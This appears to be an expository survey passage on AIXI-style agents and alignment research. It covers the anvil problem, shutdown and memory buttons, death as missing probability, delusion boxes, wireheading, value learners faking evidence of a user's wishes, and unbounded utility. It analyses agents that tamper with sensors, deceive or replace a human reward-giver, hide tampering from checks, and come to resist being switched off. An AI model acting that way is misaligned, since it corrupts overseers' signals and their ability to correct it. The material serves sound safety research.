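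One problem is that none of AIXI's hypotheses contains an exact copy of AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that cover every computable environment, but AIXI itself is incomputable. The cut-down version, AIXI$tl$, has the same problem because its own calculation takes far longer than the time limit it sets for its hypotheses.

The other is AIXI's planning equation, which takes a maximum at every future cycle. Fox points out in *Anvil Problem* that this assumes the agent will go on choosing the best action until the horizon, even if something will predictably destroy or change it before then. If a plan crushes the processor in cycle 5, the equation still assumes that the agent will take the best possible action in cycle 6.

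Critics of this argument reply that no agent can simulate itself completely, because the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. People manage with rough models of themselves, and babies soon learn that banging their heads hurts. AIXI could likewise have a rough model of the machine on the table. This is a fair answer to the problem with the hypotheses, but it doesn't solve the problem with the planning, because the equation still supplies the actions from outside the model, however good the model becomes.

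### The anvil

In a 2008 blog comment that Fox quotes, Yudkowsky gave the standard example, predicting that both AIXI and its cut-down version would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" to find out what would happen. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox made the weaker claim in 2012 that AIXI would not care if an anvil was about to fall on its head.

Yudkowsky's version needs an extra step, because AIXI isn't curious for its own sake. It would drop the anvil on its processor only if it expected to learn something useful or had a use for the wreckage. But the weaker claim, that AIXI is indifferent to losing its processor, is enough to cause trouble, because an agent like that will eventually find a plan that destroys the processor. It also can't learn from the mistake, because the first trial that could teach it about the danger would destroy it.

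Hutter doubts that AIXI would drop the anvil. He has argued that people believed in an immaterial soul for much of history and mostly got along fine. But people also feel pain, and those who can't feel it injure themselves severely, and some die. Engineers could give AIXI something similar to pain by lowering its reward whenever sensors on its casing detect damage. AIXI would then learn to avoid damage long before it understood the signal. This protection lasts only as long as AIXI can't bypass the sensors, and an agent that takes control of its reward channel would have an incentive to bypass them.

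### Existential despair

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a 2011 post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably come to doubt that its choices have any effect, and would then behave erratically. He thinks self-destruction is a mild failure by comparison.

He puts the agent in an indestructible box, which rules out anvils. One wire carries inputs into the box and another carries the agent's actions out. The laws of the universe are simple enough for the agent to infer. Two programs then predict its inputs perfectly:

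- Model 1: physics runs the universe, except that the output wire carries whatever actions the program reads.
- Model 2: physics runs the whole universe, including the computer in the box, and the program ignores the actions it reads.

Model 2 gets the inputs right because the computer in the box does produce those actions. It is also shorter, because Model 1 needs extra bits to specify which wire the actions control and how they override physics there. Christiano thinks 10,000 bits would be an optimistic estimate of that extra length. If the difference is 10,000 bits, Model 2 has $2^{10000}$ times the weight of Model 1.

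If Model 2 is true, every action leads to the same reward, so Model 2 doesn't affect how the agent compares actions. The agent still may not act as if Model 1 were true, because many programs lie between the two in length. In Christiano's example, Model 3, the agent's actions have no effect unless it outputs one particular 19-bit string, which brings a large reward on the next step. If this exception adds 200 bits to the program, Model 3 still has $2^{9800}$ times the weight of Model 1. The agent tries the string, doesn't get the large reward, and moves on to a program with a different string.

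One commenter expected these odd programs to cancel out, because for every program that rewards a string, another punishes it. Christiano had considered this and thought it very unlikely. The cancellation would have to be almost perfect, since a remainder of one part in a trillion would still outweigh Model 1. If one program in a pair is even a single bit shorter than the other, it gets twice the weight.

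A later commenter objected that AIXI's hypotheses receive the actions as input, so a program gains nothing by explaining them. That is correct, but Model 1's extra length comes from specifying where the actions go, which it has to do in any case. A better defence of the ideal AIXI is that it is incomputable, so no program can be relied on to reproduce its actions from physics, as Model 2 has to. The argument therefore applies mainly to approximations of AIXI, which is how Christiano presents it.

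Christiano sees a way that an approximation of AIXI might avoid this problem. The agent can easily check Model 1's predictions for the output wire, because it knows what it output. It can check Model 2 on only a few bits, since it has no time to simulate a universe that contains itself. If it treats every unchecked bit as a possible error, it may favor Model 1. Christiano doubts this solution, partly because a good approximate reasoner probably wouldn't treat unchecked bits that way. An agent that could watch its own hardware would also see the signals forming before they reached the wire, which removes most of Model 1's advantage. And if the agent did favor Model 1, it would believe that the wire takes the right values without a physical cause, so it would still have the anvil problem.

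### Four buttons

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, worked out in 2011 what AIXI might protect once it has had plenty of practice. He imagined a world containing objects called Grues and an agent that tries to maximise the number of Grues, summed over time. At each step the agent outputs 1 to create a Grue or 0 to destroy one, then observes the time and the number of Grues. The world also has a button, whose effect is different in each of his four cases.

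Yudkowsky objected to the set-up because, to AIXI, Grues are at most hidden variables inside a program that generates its inputs. He later made the same argument to Karnofsky. He is right about AIXI, but the cases are still useful if we make the reward equal to the observed count and suppose that the agent can't forge it.

*The button switches the agent off for one step.* The agent never experiences being off and just sees the clock jump from $n$ to $n+2$. If it counts only the Grues it observes, the jump may not matter to it. But if Grues decay or thieves take them while nobody is guarding them, the agent loses Grues during the jump and learns to stop people from pressing the button. It may also learn to avoid power surges and knocks that cause similar jumps. Armstrong concludes that AIXI would most likely end up protecting its existence without "realising" what it is. The agent can learn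 to do this because it comes back on each time and sees what it has lost, so it couldn't learn the same way from a button that switched it off permanently.

The button flips the agent's utility function, so while the button is down, the agent outputs 0 and destroys Grues. When it later looks back, it finds that every 1 it output created a Grue and every 0 destroyed one, so nothing about the world needs explaining. Armstrong concludes that the agent would not protect its utility function at all.

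Several commenters doubted this, saying that an effective agent would surely notice that Grues disappear whenever someone presses the button. Armstrong replied that the agent already knows they disappear because it output a 0, and that it has no interest in why it did so. Another commenter suggested that the agent would adopt the hypothesis "some entity makes or destroys Grues depending on this switch", because it describes the past so well. Armstrong seems to be right on AIXI's actual definition, because its hypotheses take the actions as given and get no extra weight for predicting them. The longer hypothesis about the switch therefore gets less weight than the shorter one without it. AIXI also plans on the assumption that it will maximise Grues in every future cycle, whatever the button does.

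If the button erases the agent's memory, the agent can never learn that erasure is bad, because it loses the evidence each time. It might still protect its memory indirectly if erasure sometimes fails and leaves a harmful alteration.

If the button alters the agent's memory, Armstrong expects the agent to notice. It might remember having 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and then 6 Grues, although it knows no way to make two at once. Because it trusts its memories, it concludes that the world did something strange, and it tries to make this happen more often if the change was good and less often if it was bad. If the button changes a memory from ten steps earlier, the agent can't treat the press as the cause, because the press came later. But it could find that the strange events tend to happen when people are in a certain frame of mind, and start trying to influence people's frames of mind.

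One commenter doubted this last case. After the alteration, the agent considers only programs that fit its new history, so as far as it can tell, the world was always like that. To connect the button press with the change, it would need a program in which later events alter earlier inputs, which AIXI's hypotheses don't allow. Armstrong answered that he meant clumsy alterations, and that people's plans to press the button could come before the moment whose record they change. His answer works only when the plan comes early enough, so it covers fewer alterations than his original conclusion suggests.

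### Teaching an agent to act as if it cared

Armstrong returned to the question in a 2014 post, *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* This time a human teacher controls the reward channel. The teacher lowers the reward whenever something dangerous comes near the machine, so AIXI gets better at keeping dangerous things away. If a robot repairs the machine after mild damage, the teacher can reward AIXI for leaving the robot alone or improving it. AIXI would never learn that the machine is itself, but after enough varied lessons it might behave as if it had. Armstrong thought similar lessons might also cure existential despair. He didn't claim that any of this would work, and said it might take a teacher of "unfeasibly large intelligence".

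A commenter pointed out that AIXI might learn a slightly different rule, such as "a human sensing danger is bad". People are imperfect at sensing danger, so this rule would predict the rewards better than the intended one. AIXI could follow it by removing the teacher's fear and then experimenting with nuclear weapons. Armstrong agreed that the point was valid. AIXI would be confusing a message, the teacher's fear, with what the message is about, the danger. The same confusion leads a reward maximiser to seek control of its reward button.

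Another commenter argued that training is a roundabout way of choosing a prior. If the lessons form a string $s_0$, the trained agent assigns later events $s$ the probability

$$P'(s)=P(s_0 s\mid s_0)$$

and a designer who knows what prior the agent ought to have could write it in directly. Carried far enough, this would mean building an agent on quite different principles from AIXI's.

Cole Wyeth has proposed a smaller change. If engineers use electrodes to make the machine output actions that AIXI would not have chosen, then on the natural extension of the definition, AIXI takes those actions as given and continues from there. It doesn't treat them as evidence about its environment, so it learns nothing about its hardware from them.

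Wyeth's version ignores the record of past actions. At each step it recomputes, from its inputs alone, what it would have done in the past. If $a$ is the recorded sequence of actions, $e$ the sequence of inputs and $a^*(e)$ the recomputed actions, then

$$\pi_{\text{off}}(a,e)=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*(e),e)$$

If the recomputed action was "move the arm right" but the camera shows the arm moving left, the agent has to explain the mismatch by something in the environment. After some gentle tampering, it can learn that its choices fail to take effect whenever someone disturbs a certain computer. An anvil would disturb that computer permanently, so the agent expects a permanent loss of control, and perhaps of reward, and keeps the anvil away. The same change might make it wary of Armstrong's second button, because once the button was up again, the agent would recompute its past action as 1, even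 though the Grues had disappeared.

Wyeth proves that this agent copes with interference as well as ordinary AIXI would if the interference were part of its environment, in the sense that both agents receive any given sequence of inputs with the same probability. The argument that the agent would therefore dodge anvils is informal. It only works if engineers tamper with the machine before the agent becomes powerful and the agent sees what its actions turned into. An approximation might also mistake its own past errors for tampering. In the post series *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth argues more broadly that researchers should state AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously. He expects that many of them can be repaired or won't arise in practice.

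### Death as missing probability

AIXI can't represent its own computation stopping, but it can represent its inputs stopping. The universal prior adds up to slightly less than 1 because some programs produce output for a while and then get stuck. No algorithm can weed them all out. Suppose two programs of equal weight fit the history, and one predicts another input while the other produces nothing more. The probabilities for the next input then add up to only one half. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose to read the missing half as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. For an environment $\nu$, the missing probability, or semimeasure loss, at step $t$ is

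$$L_\nu(h,a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t)$$

where $h$ is the history so far. They call this death because AIXI is a rule that maps histories to actions, and if no input completes the next cycle, the rule has nothing to act on.

Martin and colleagues define death as the end of the agent's inputs, without reference to hardware. AIXI's hypotheses include a program that simulates physics and stops producing inputs when the anvil lands, and another that produces blank inputs forever afterwards. Both fit a past without anvils equally well. One commenter on AIXI rejects the death interpretation altogether, arguing that the machine's destruction never happens in AIXI's model. Martin and colleagues' theorems cover how the agent treats the end of its inputs, but not whether it would expect an anvil to cause that end.

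They first show that death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody wrote this zero into the agent. It is there because a future without inputs adds nothing to the sum. (Hutter's original equation is harsher. It counts only programs that keep producing inputs up to cycle $m$, so a program that stops early contributes nothing, not even the rewards it gave before stopping.)

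Whether the agent avoids death then depends on the sign of its rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that already knows its true environment. If all rewards are at least zero, and some available action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is the worst outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0. In the second case, holding the reward button down for ever is worth as much as dying at once.

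Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to define a forbidden threshold. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too. It would need a fairly safe way to destroy itself, which is hard to design. The proposal also requires the agent to know which physical events would end its inputs, and dualism puts that knowledge in doubt.

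### What AIXI believes about its own death

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the risk of death from experience, but it only ever observes its own survival. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ has a 10% risk of death at every step. A rival hypothesis, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, makes the same predictions except that it shares this 10% among the possible inputs, so death never happens. Each time the agent survives, the odds of $\mu$ against $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ fall by a factor of 0.9. If the odds start even, after 50 steps they are about 200 to 1 in favour of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. Counting only these two hypotheses, the agent's estimate of the risk has fallen from 5% to about 0.05%, while the true risk is still 10%.

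Martin and colleagues prove that the odds of $\mu$ against $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ can never rise, because only the agent's death could raise them and the agent learns nothing from its death. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on its actual path goes to zero in the long run, however dangerous the environment is.

Martin and colleagues remark that AIXI becomes sure it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving. Suppose one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never experiences surviving a jump, and it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. But an agent that has survived a long run of real dangers has learned to expect none, even though it is the agent that would benefit most from caution.

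### The same agent with every reward lowered

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. An agent has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one in two chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$, so later rewards count for less.

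An agent that always takes action 1 gets

$$V_1=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 1=1$$

An agent that always takes action 2 is still receiving rewards at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so it gets

$$V_2=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\frac{2}{3}$$

The agent therefore chooses the safe action. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the safe action gives a reward of −1 at every step, for a total of −1. The risky action gives 0 for as long as the agent lives, and death also gives 0, for a total of 0. The agent now prefers the risky action, with its 50% chance of death at every step, although the difference between the two actions' rewards is still one unit and the risks haven't changed.

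In an ordinary decision problem, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan collects the addition equally often. Here a plan collects it only while the agent is alive. Adding $c$ to every reward changes the safe plan's value to $1+c$ and the risky plan's to $(2+c)/3$, so the constant affects the safe plan three times as much. The two plans are equal at $c=-\tfrac12$, and below that the agent prefers the risky one. At $c=-\tfrac34$, for example, the rewards are still positive, at 0.25 and 1.25, but the risky plan is worth about 0.42 and the safe plan only 0.25. An agent with positive rewards therefore avoids certain death but may still take a large risk for a better reward.

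Whether AIXI avoids death depends on where its designer put zero on the reward scale, and a designer could easily choose the scale without thinking about death at all. It is therefore misleading to say that AIXI has a drive to survive. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would value its death by the number of paperclips the world would contain without it, because paperclips go on existing after the machine stops. It would protect itself to the extent that it expected its survival to lead to more paperclips, and adding a constant to the value of every possible world would not change that.

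### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may have run out of predictions. In their alternative reading, the missing probability represents a part of the future the agent knows nothing about. The agent then considers every way of sharing that probability among possible continuations, and judges each plan by the worst of them. This worst-case value is calculated with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

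If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever, and the answer is the same as under the death reading. But in the example with two actions, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step and the risky plan is worth $\tfrac43$. A third option is to ignore any program that has stopped predicting and rescale the weights of the rest to add up to 1. The risky plan is then worth 2, because the agent assigns death zero probability.

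| Reading of the missing probability | Safe plan | Risky plan | After subtracting 2 from every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent dies | 1 | 2/3 | −1 and 0: the preference flips |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −1 and −2/3: no change |
| Ignored, with the rest rescaled | 1 | 2 | −1 and 0: no change |

Both alternatives remove the odd dependence on where zero lies, but they do so by giving up the idea that the agent's inputs can really end. If action 2 does kill the agent half the time, an agent that follows either alternative will still choose that action. Wyeth and Hutter favour the ignorance reading partly because it can make the agent's values easier to approximate by computation. They concede that ignorance alone doesn't require the agent to assume the worst, and they leave open whether a better-justified way of rescaling exists.

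## Goals defined over what the agent observes

AIXI's interest in its reward button and its changeable attitude to death both come from the reward, so the simplest repair is to delete the reward from the input and build the scoring into the agent. Daniel Dewey described an agent of this kind in 2011. It receives only observations, and its designers give it a utility function $U$ that assigns a number to the whole history of actions and observations. In cycle $k$ it takes the action

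$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\,U(h)$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the history so far and $h$ runs over every complete history that could follow. Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, made the same change inside AIXI's own equation. Anja Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, kept Hutter's planning and his prior, and put $U$ where the sum of rewards had been:

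$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}U(a_1o_1\dots a_mo_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Heinisch illustrates the advantage of giving an agent its own utility function with a man called Bob, who presses a button to reward the agent. A reward maximiser can threaten Bob, deceive him, or replace him with someone more compliant. If the agent has its own utility function $U$, pressing the button raises the agent's utility only if the designers wrote that into $U$.

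Heinisch calls this approach strictly harder than using rewards but strictly safer. The designers could always define $U$ as the sum of the rewards, so they lose no options. But they have to settle on $U$ before they switch the agent on, whereas Bob can decide as he goes along. The safety claim holds for the best choice of $U$ but not for every choice, since designers who write a bad function can easily do worse than Bob. She admits that the phrase "we can just define" a utility function hides the really hard question of how to recognise and describe the patterns people value.

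A commenter on her post thought the real difficulty was instead how an agent with only its sensory data to go on could tell real utility from apparent utility.

### The paperclip counter

Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory and watches a six-digit production counter through a camera. The designers define $U$ as the last number the camera sees. If the agent makes 1,000 paperclips a day for 100 days, the counter reaches 100,000. The agent could instead try to rewire the display to show 999,999. If a failed attempt leaves the reading at 0, rewiring has the higher expected $U$ whenever its chance of success exceeds about 10%.

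The agent in Cohen's argument had to experiment to learn that its reward depended on the camera and not the box. This agent doesn't need the experiment, because its designers defined $U$ in terms of what the camera records.

The designers could write a better function that ignores the counter and looks for paperclips in the images, compares several cameras, and checks the weight of the crates. Each check makes forgery harder, but a capable agent may still find it easier than making paperclips. $U$ can also take the agent's actions into account, so the designers could give a score of 0 to any history in which the agent carries a photograph towards a lens. The agent would then look for a method that leaves no trace in the history, such as paying someone to change the cameras while they are switched off. If a real factory and a fake one lead to the same history, $U$ has to give them the same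 score.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study forgery of this kind in general. They split the environment into an inner environment, which plays the part of the real world, and a delusion box that sits between it and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program $d_t$. The inner environment responds to the action with an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

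$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first, the program passes observations through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that part of its output controls a box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident of this as their arguments require. Because the box changes only the agent's inputs, not its computation, even a dualistic agent like AIXI can understand and use one.

Ring and Orseau then compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different utility functions. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" because they haven't rigorously proved all of them.

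The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is a special case, sets the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box being there, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, because honest work in a world without a box can't earn more than 1. The agent therefore starts to use the box no later than when

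$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

This is about 71% for an agent that earns 0.6 by honest work and about 91% for one that earns 0.9. Either agent would switch sooner if honest work earned no more in a world without a box than in a world with one.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, only once, when its observations meet a fixed condition, and this utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose honest work would meet the condition in 10 steps, but any run of three suitable observations also meets it. Honest work is worth at most $2^{-10}$, while the box is worth at least $P\cdot 2^{-3}$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. An agent that wants to see a certain number on the paperclip counter is a goal-seeking agent.

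The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It keeps mispredicting the real world, so it uses the box to produce monotonous observations. Both this agent and the goal-seeking one have to replace their observations, so they blind themselves to the world. The reward-seeking agent only needs to overwrite its reward and can still observe everything else. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's behaviour to human drug use, but they think the two blinded agents resemble human users more closely.

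Only the knowledge-seeking agent declines the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible by some distant step. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that still fit the history. When the agent uses the box to choose its own observations, every program that contains such a box predicts them equally well, so they rule out none of these programs. Suppose the programs with a box have a combined weight of 1/8 and the true program has a weight of 1/1000. An agent that always uses the box can never get the remaining weight below 1/8, while one that observes the real world can bring it down towards 1/1000. The argument applies to an agent that already knows its environment, and shows only that it won't use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

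They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But this is little help to someone designing a paperclip maximiser. The agent is interested in the real world because it is harder to predict than anything the agent could program into the box, and the agent doesn't care what the information is about. A long series of coin tosses would suit it, since each toss rules out about half of the remaining weight. It refuses the box because of this particular goal, so the designers of a paperclip maximiser couldn't copy the refusal without also copying the goal.

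Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code, where the agent sees its current code as part of each observation. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zeros. The reward-seeking agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is also the best policy for an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The goal-seeking agent might make itself safe before using the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has to watch the world to avoid danger, but it makes prediction errors whenever it does.

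### What "well-specified" has to mean

In a 2013 follow-up post, Heinisch replied that an agent with a well-specified utility function would not choose to build a delusion box. Her proof used Alex Mennen's suggestion to let the utility function also depend on which program is running the environment.

She supposes that a single action $a$ builds the box in some environments but not in others, and that the agent can take it only in the last cycle. Let $B$ be the set of environments in which $a$ builds the box. The designers are clever enough to identify all of them and to give no utility to building the box there. The value of the action is then

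$$V(a)=\sum_{q\notin B}w_q\,U_q(a)$$

where $w_q$ is the weight of environment $q$ given the history, and $U_q(a)$ is the utility of taking the action there. Every environment in which the action would produce a delusion has dropped out of the sum, so the agent never takes $a$ for the sake of the delusion.

The agent may still build the box by accident. Suppose that $B$ has a total weight of 0.1, that $a$ is worth 5 in all other environments, and that the alternative is worth 3 everywhere. The agent takes $a$, because $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ is more than 3, and has a 10% chance of ending up deluded. Heinisch allows for this when she says that the agent takes the action if it is beneficial, and not wireheading, in some of the environments that seem likely.

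The larger problem is the assumption that the designers can write $B$ down. They would have to recognise every way of fooling the sensors in every program the agent might consider. If they could do this, they would already have solved the problem the delusion box was meant to illustrate. Heinisch shows how easily designers can get a utility function wrong by imagining some who assign large numbers to sequences of actions that lead to the rescue of a damsel in distress. They don't foresee that the agent is far more likely to save a princess by playing Super Mario. On her account, the first three of Ring and Orseau's agents have utility functions that make this sort of mistake easy. Her lemma is best read as showing that an agent that uses the box is pursuing its utility function correctly, and that the designers gave it the wrong one.

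### Learning the goal from evidence

If nobody can write the right utility function in advance, perhaps the agent can learn it. Dewey's 2011 proposal also includes a "value learner", which starts with a range of candidate utility functions and a rule for how evidence bears on them. It replaces the single function $U(h)$ with an average:

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

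The factor $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right function, given the history $h$. The agent therefore judges each possible future using the beliefs about its goal that it would hold in that future.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to bring you a sandwich, either at home or at work. Suppose the drone thinks you are equally likely to want it at either place. If it flies off at once, it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. If it can ring you first and be 90% sure of the answer, its expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so it asks first.

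The same formula can reward the drone for interfering with the answer. Suppose your answer would settle the matter, and that deliveries to your home always arrive while half of those to your workplace fail. If you are equally likely to say "home" or "workplace", and the drone waits for your honest answer, its expected score is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75. But if it can fake a message from you that says "home", and its rule for evidence treats messages as genuine, its expected score is 1. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) examines the conditions under which agents that learn their values have this incentive, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Designers of a value learner don't have to write down the goal itself, but they do have to write a rule for what counts as evidence of the goal, and that rule has to recognise forgeries.

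Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, look for a condition that removes the incentive without requiring a list of forgeries. In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state $s$ of the world. A person or a program judges the state by the true utility function $u^*$ and sends out the reward $u^*(s)$. The state may include a tampered sensor, so the reward $r$ that the agent sees can be different. The agent has two sets of beliefs:

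- $B$ covers what will happen: the probability $B(s\mid a)$ of each state, and the probability $B(r\mid s)$ of seeing each reward there.
- $C$ covers the goal: the probability $C(u)$ that $u$ is the true utility function, and from this the probability $C(r\mid s)$ that the true utility of $s$ is $r$.

When the agent sees a reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every candidate $u$ that gives $s$ a different utility. Write $\bar u(s,r)$ for the average utility of $s$ according to the candidates that survive, weighted by their probabilities. The value of an action is

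$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,\bar u(s,r)$$

This is equivalent to maximising reward. Every candidate that survives satisfies $u(s)=r$, so $\bar u(s,r)=r$ and the whole expression is the expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter show the effect with a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. Both candidate functions give 0 for the neutral position. For losing, one gives −1 and has probability 2/3, and the other gives +1 and has probability 1/3. The agent's best plan is to lose and set its sensor to always report 1. A reward of 1 in a lost position rules out the more likely candidate, so the agent becomes certain that losing was the goal. This plan has a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

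Their remedy is to let the agent consider only actions that are "consistency preserving". For every state the action might lead to, and for every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The reward the agent expects to see must have the same probabilities as the true utility it expects the state to have. In the lost position, the true utility is 1 with a probability of only 1/3, but the fixed sensor reports 1 with certainty, so the action fails the test. Under this condition, $r$ cancels out of the value of every remaining action:

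$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

Losing is now worth $\tfrac23\cdot(-1)+\tfrac13\cdot 1=-\tfrac13$, and the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it sees. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. In this comparison, a self-deluding agent is like someone who decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

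They also ran a toy version with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings. The reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum of 3. The constrained agent worked out $C$ correctly and chose among the permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor. The experiment confirms that the algebra works when the agent has an accurate model and can go directly to any state.

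The result also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree wherever the sensor is accurate. Otherwise, the test will forbid legitimate actions. Everitt and Hutter show how to derive $C$ from $B$ if the designers know a few states in which the sensor is certainly accurate, and two well-chosen states were enough for the 10 candidate functions in their experiment. They leave open how to do this reliably for a realistic agent, and how to extend the proof beyond a single action and a single reward. The condition removes the incentive for delusion, but it doesn't forbid every delusion. For instance, in the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because both candidates give 0 there.

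In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter discuss a more awkward case, in which one of the candidate utility functions scores the sensor reading itself. That candidate fits every reward the agent could ever see, tampered with or not, so no evidence can rule it out, and it gives the agent a reason to tamper. This is Cohen's camera hypothesis recast as a hypothesis about the goal. Everitt and Hutter prove that the problem disappears if every candidate ignores the state of the sensor, and they suggest that otherwise a low prior probability might keep this candidate harmless. To make the candidates ignore the sensor, designers must specify which part of the agent's model is the sensor and which part is the world. The candidates already score states of that model, so the scheme goes somewhat beyond a goal defined over observations.

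### Unlimited paperclips and infinite expectations

An agent can compare plans by expected utility only if the expected utilities exist. Heinisch points out that they do for her agent, because a finite set of possible inputs and a fixed last cycle leave only finitely many histories to average over. But a paperclip maximiser is supposed to want paperclips without limit, for as long as anyone can make them. If its utility has no upper limit over an endless future, its expected utility may not exist.

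De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent whose utility function $U$ scores infinite sequences of inputs. He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a nonzero probability, with a computable lower bound on each. He also assumes that $U$ is "computably unbounded", meaning that for any number, there is a finite run of inputs from which a program can confirm that the utility will be at least that high. He proves that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If $U$ is unbounded below as well as above, the expected utility is always undefined.

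The trouble comes from short programs that produce enormous numbers. A program that predicts $10^{10^{100}}$ paperclips may be only a few hundred bits longer than one that predicts a million. Its weight is smaller by a factor of perhaps $2^{300}$, which is negligible next to the increase in paperclips. De Blanc makes this precise with a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs. Given any computable function, $B(n)$ exceeds it for infinitely many $n$. For each program that sets a new record, he constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then delivers at least as much utility as the number the program outputs. The probabilities can't shrink fast enough to compensate, so infinitely many terms in the sum are at least 1, and the sum doesn't converge.

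These environments yield utility whatever the agent does, so they add the same infinite series to every policy's expected utility. More evidence doesn't help, because de Blanc can construct a new series to fit any history.

The earlier paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) reached a similar conclusion in a simpler setting, where the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge exactly when the function is bounded. The unfinished draft *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* also argues, from different assumptions, that expected utilities diverge when the utility function is unbounded.

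De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid his theorem's conclusion. The agent could consider fewer environments, or use a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of the inputs, it has no upper limit but its expected value is finite. Utility could also depend on more than the agent's inputs. De Blanc thinks the assumption that it depends only on inputs may be his most questionable, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. The theorem wouldn't apply without this assumption, but he warns that a similar argument might. The simplest solution is to put an upper limit on utility.

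For paperclips, one such function is $U=N/(N+10^{12})$, where $N$ is the number of paperclips. More is always better, but $U$ never reaches 1. An agent with this function is much more cautious than one whose utility is just $N$. With $10^{15}$ paperclips, its utility is about 0.9990, and ten times as many would raise it only to about 0.9999, so it would turn down a gamble that multiplied its paperclips by ten but carried a 0.1% risk of losing them all. The agent whose utility is $N$ would accept the same tenfold gamble at any risk below 90%. Designers who bound the utility function therefore have to choose a scale, beyond which the agent cares more about protecting what it has than about adding to it.

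### When waiting is always better

A bounded utility function can still leave the agent without a best plan. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions, wait and press. The first press earns $1-1/t$ if it happens at step $t$, and nothing else earns anything. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns 0. A paperclip maximiser could face the same problem if each year spent building factories increased the number of paperclips it could eventually make. Building for one more year would always be better, so it might never make a paperclip.

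Wyeth and Hutter rule this out by requiring the utility function to be continuous. For an infinite history $\omega$ with first $n$ steps $\omega_{1:n}$, this means

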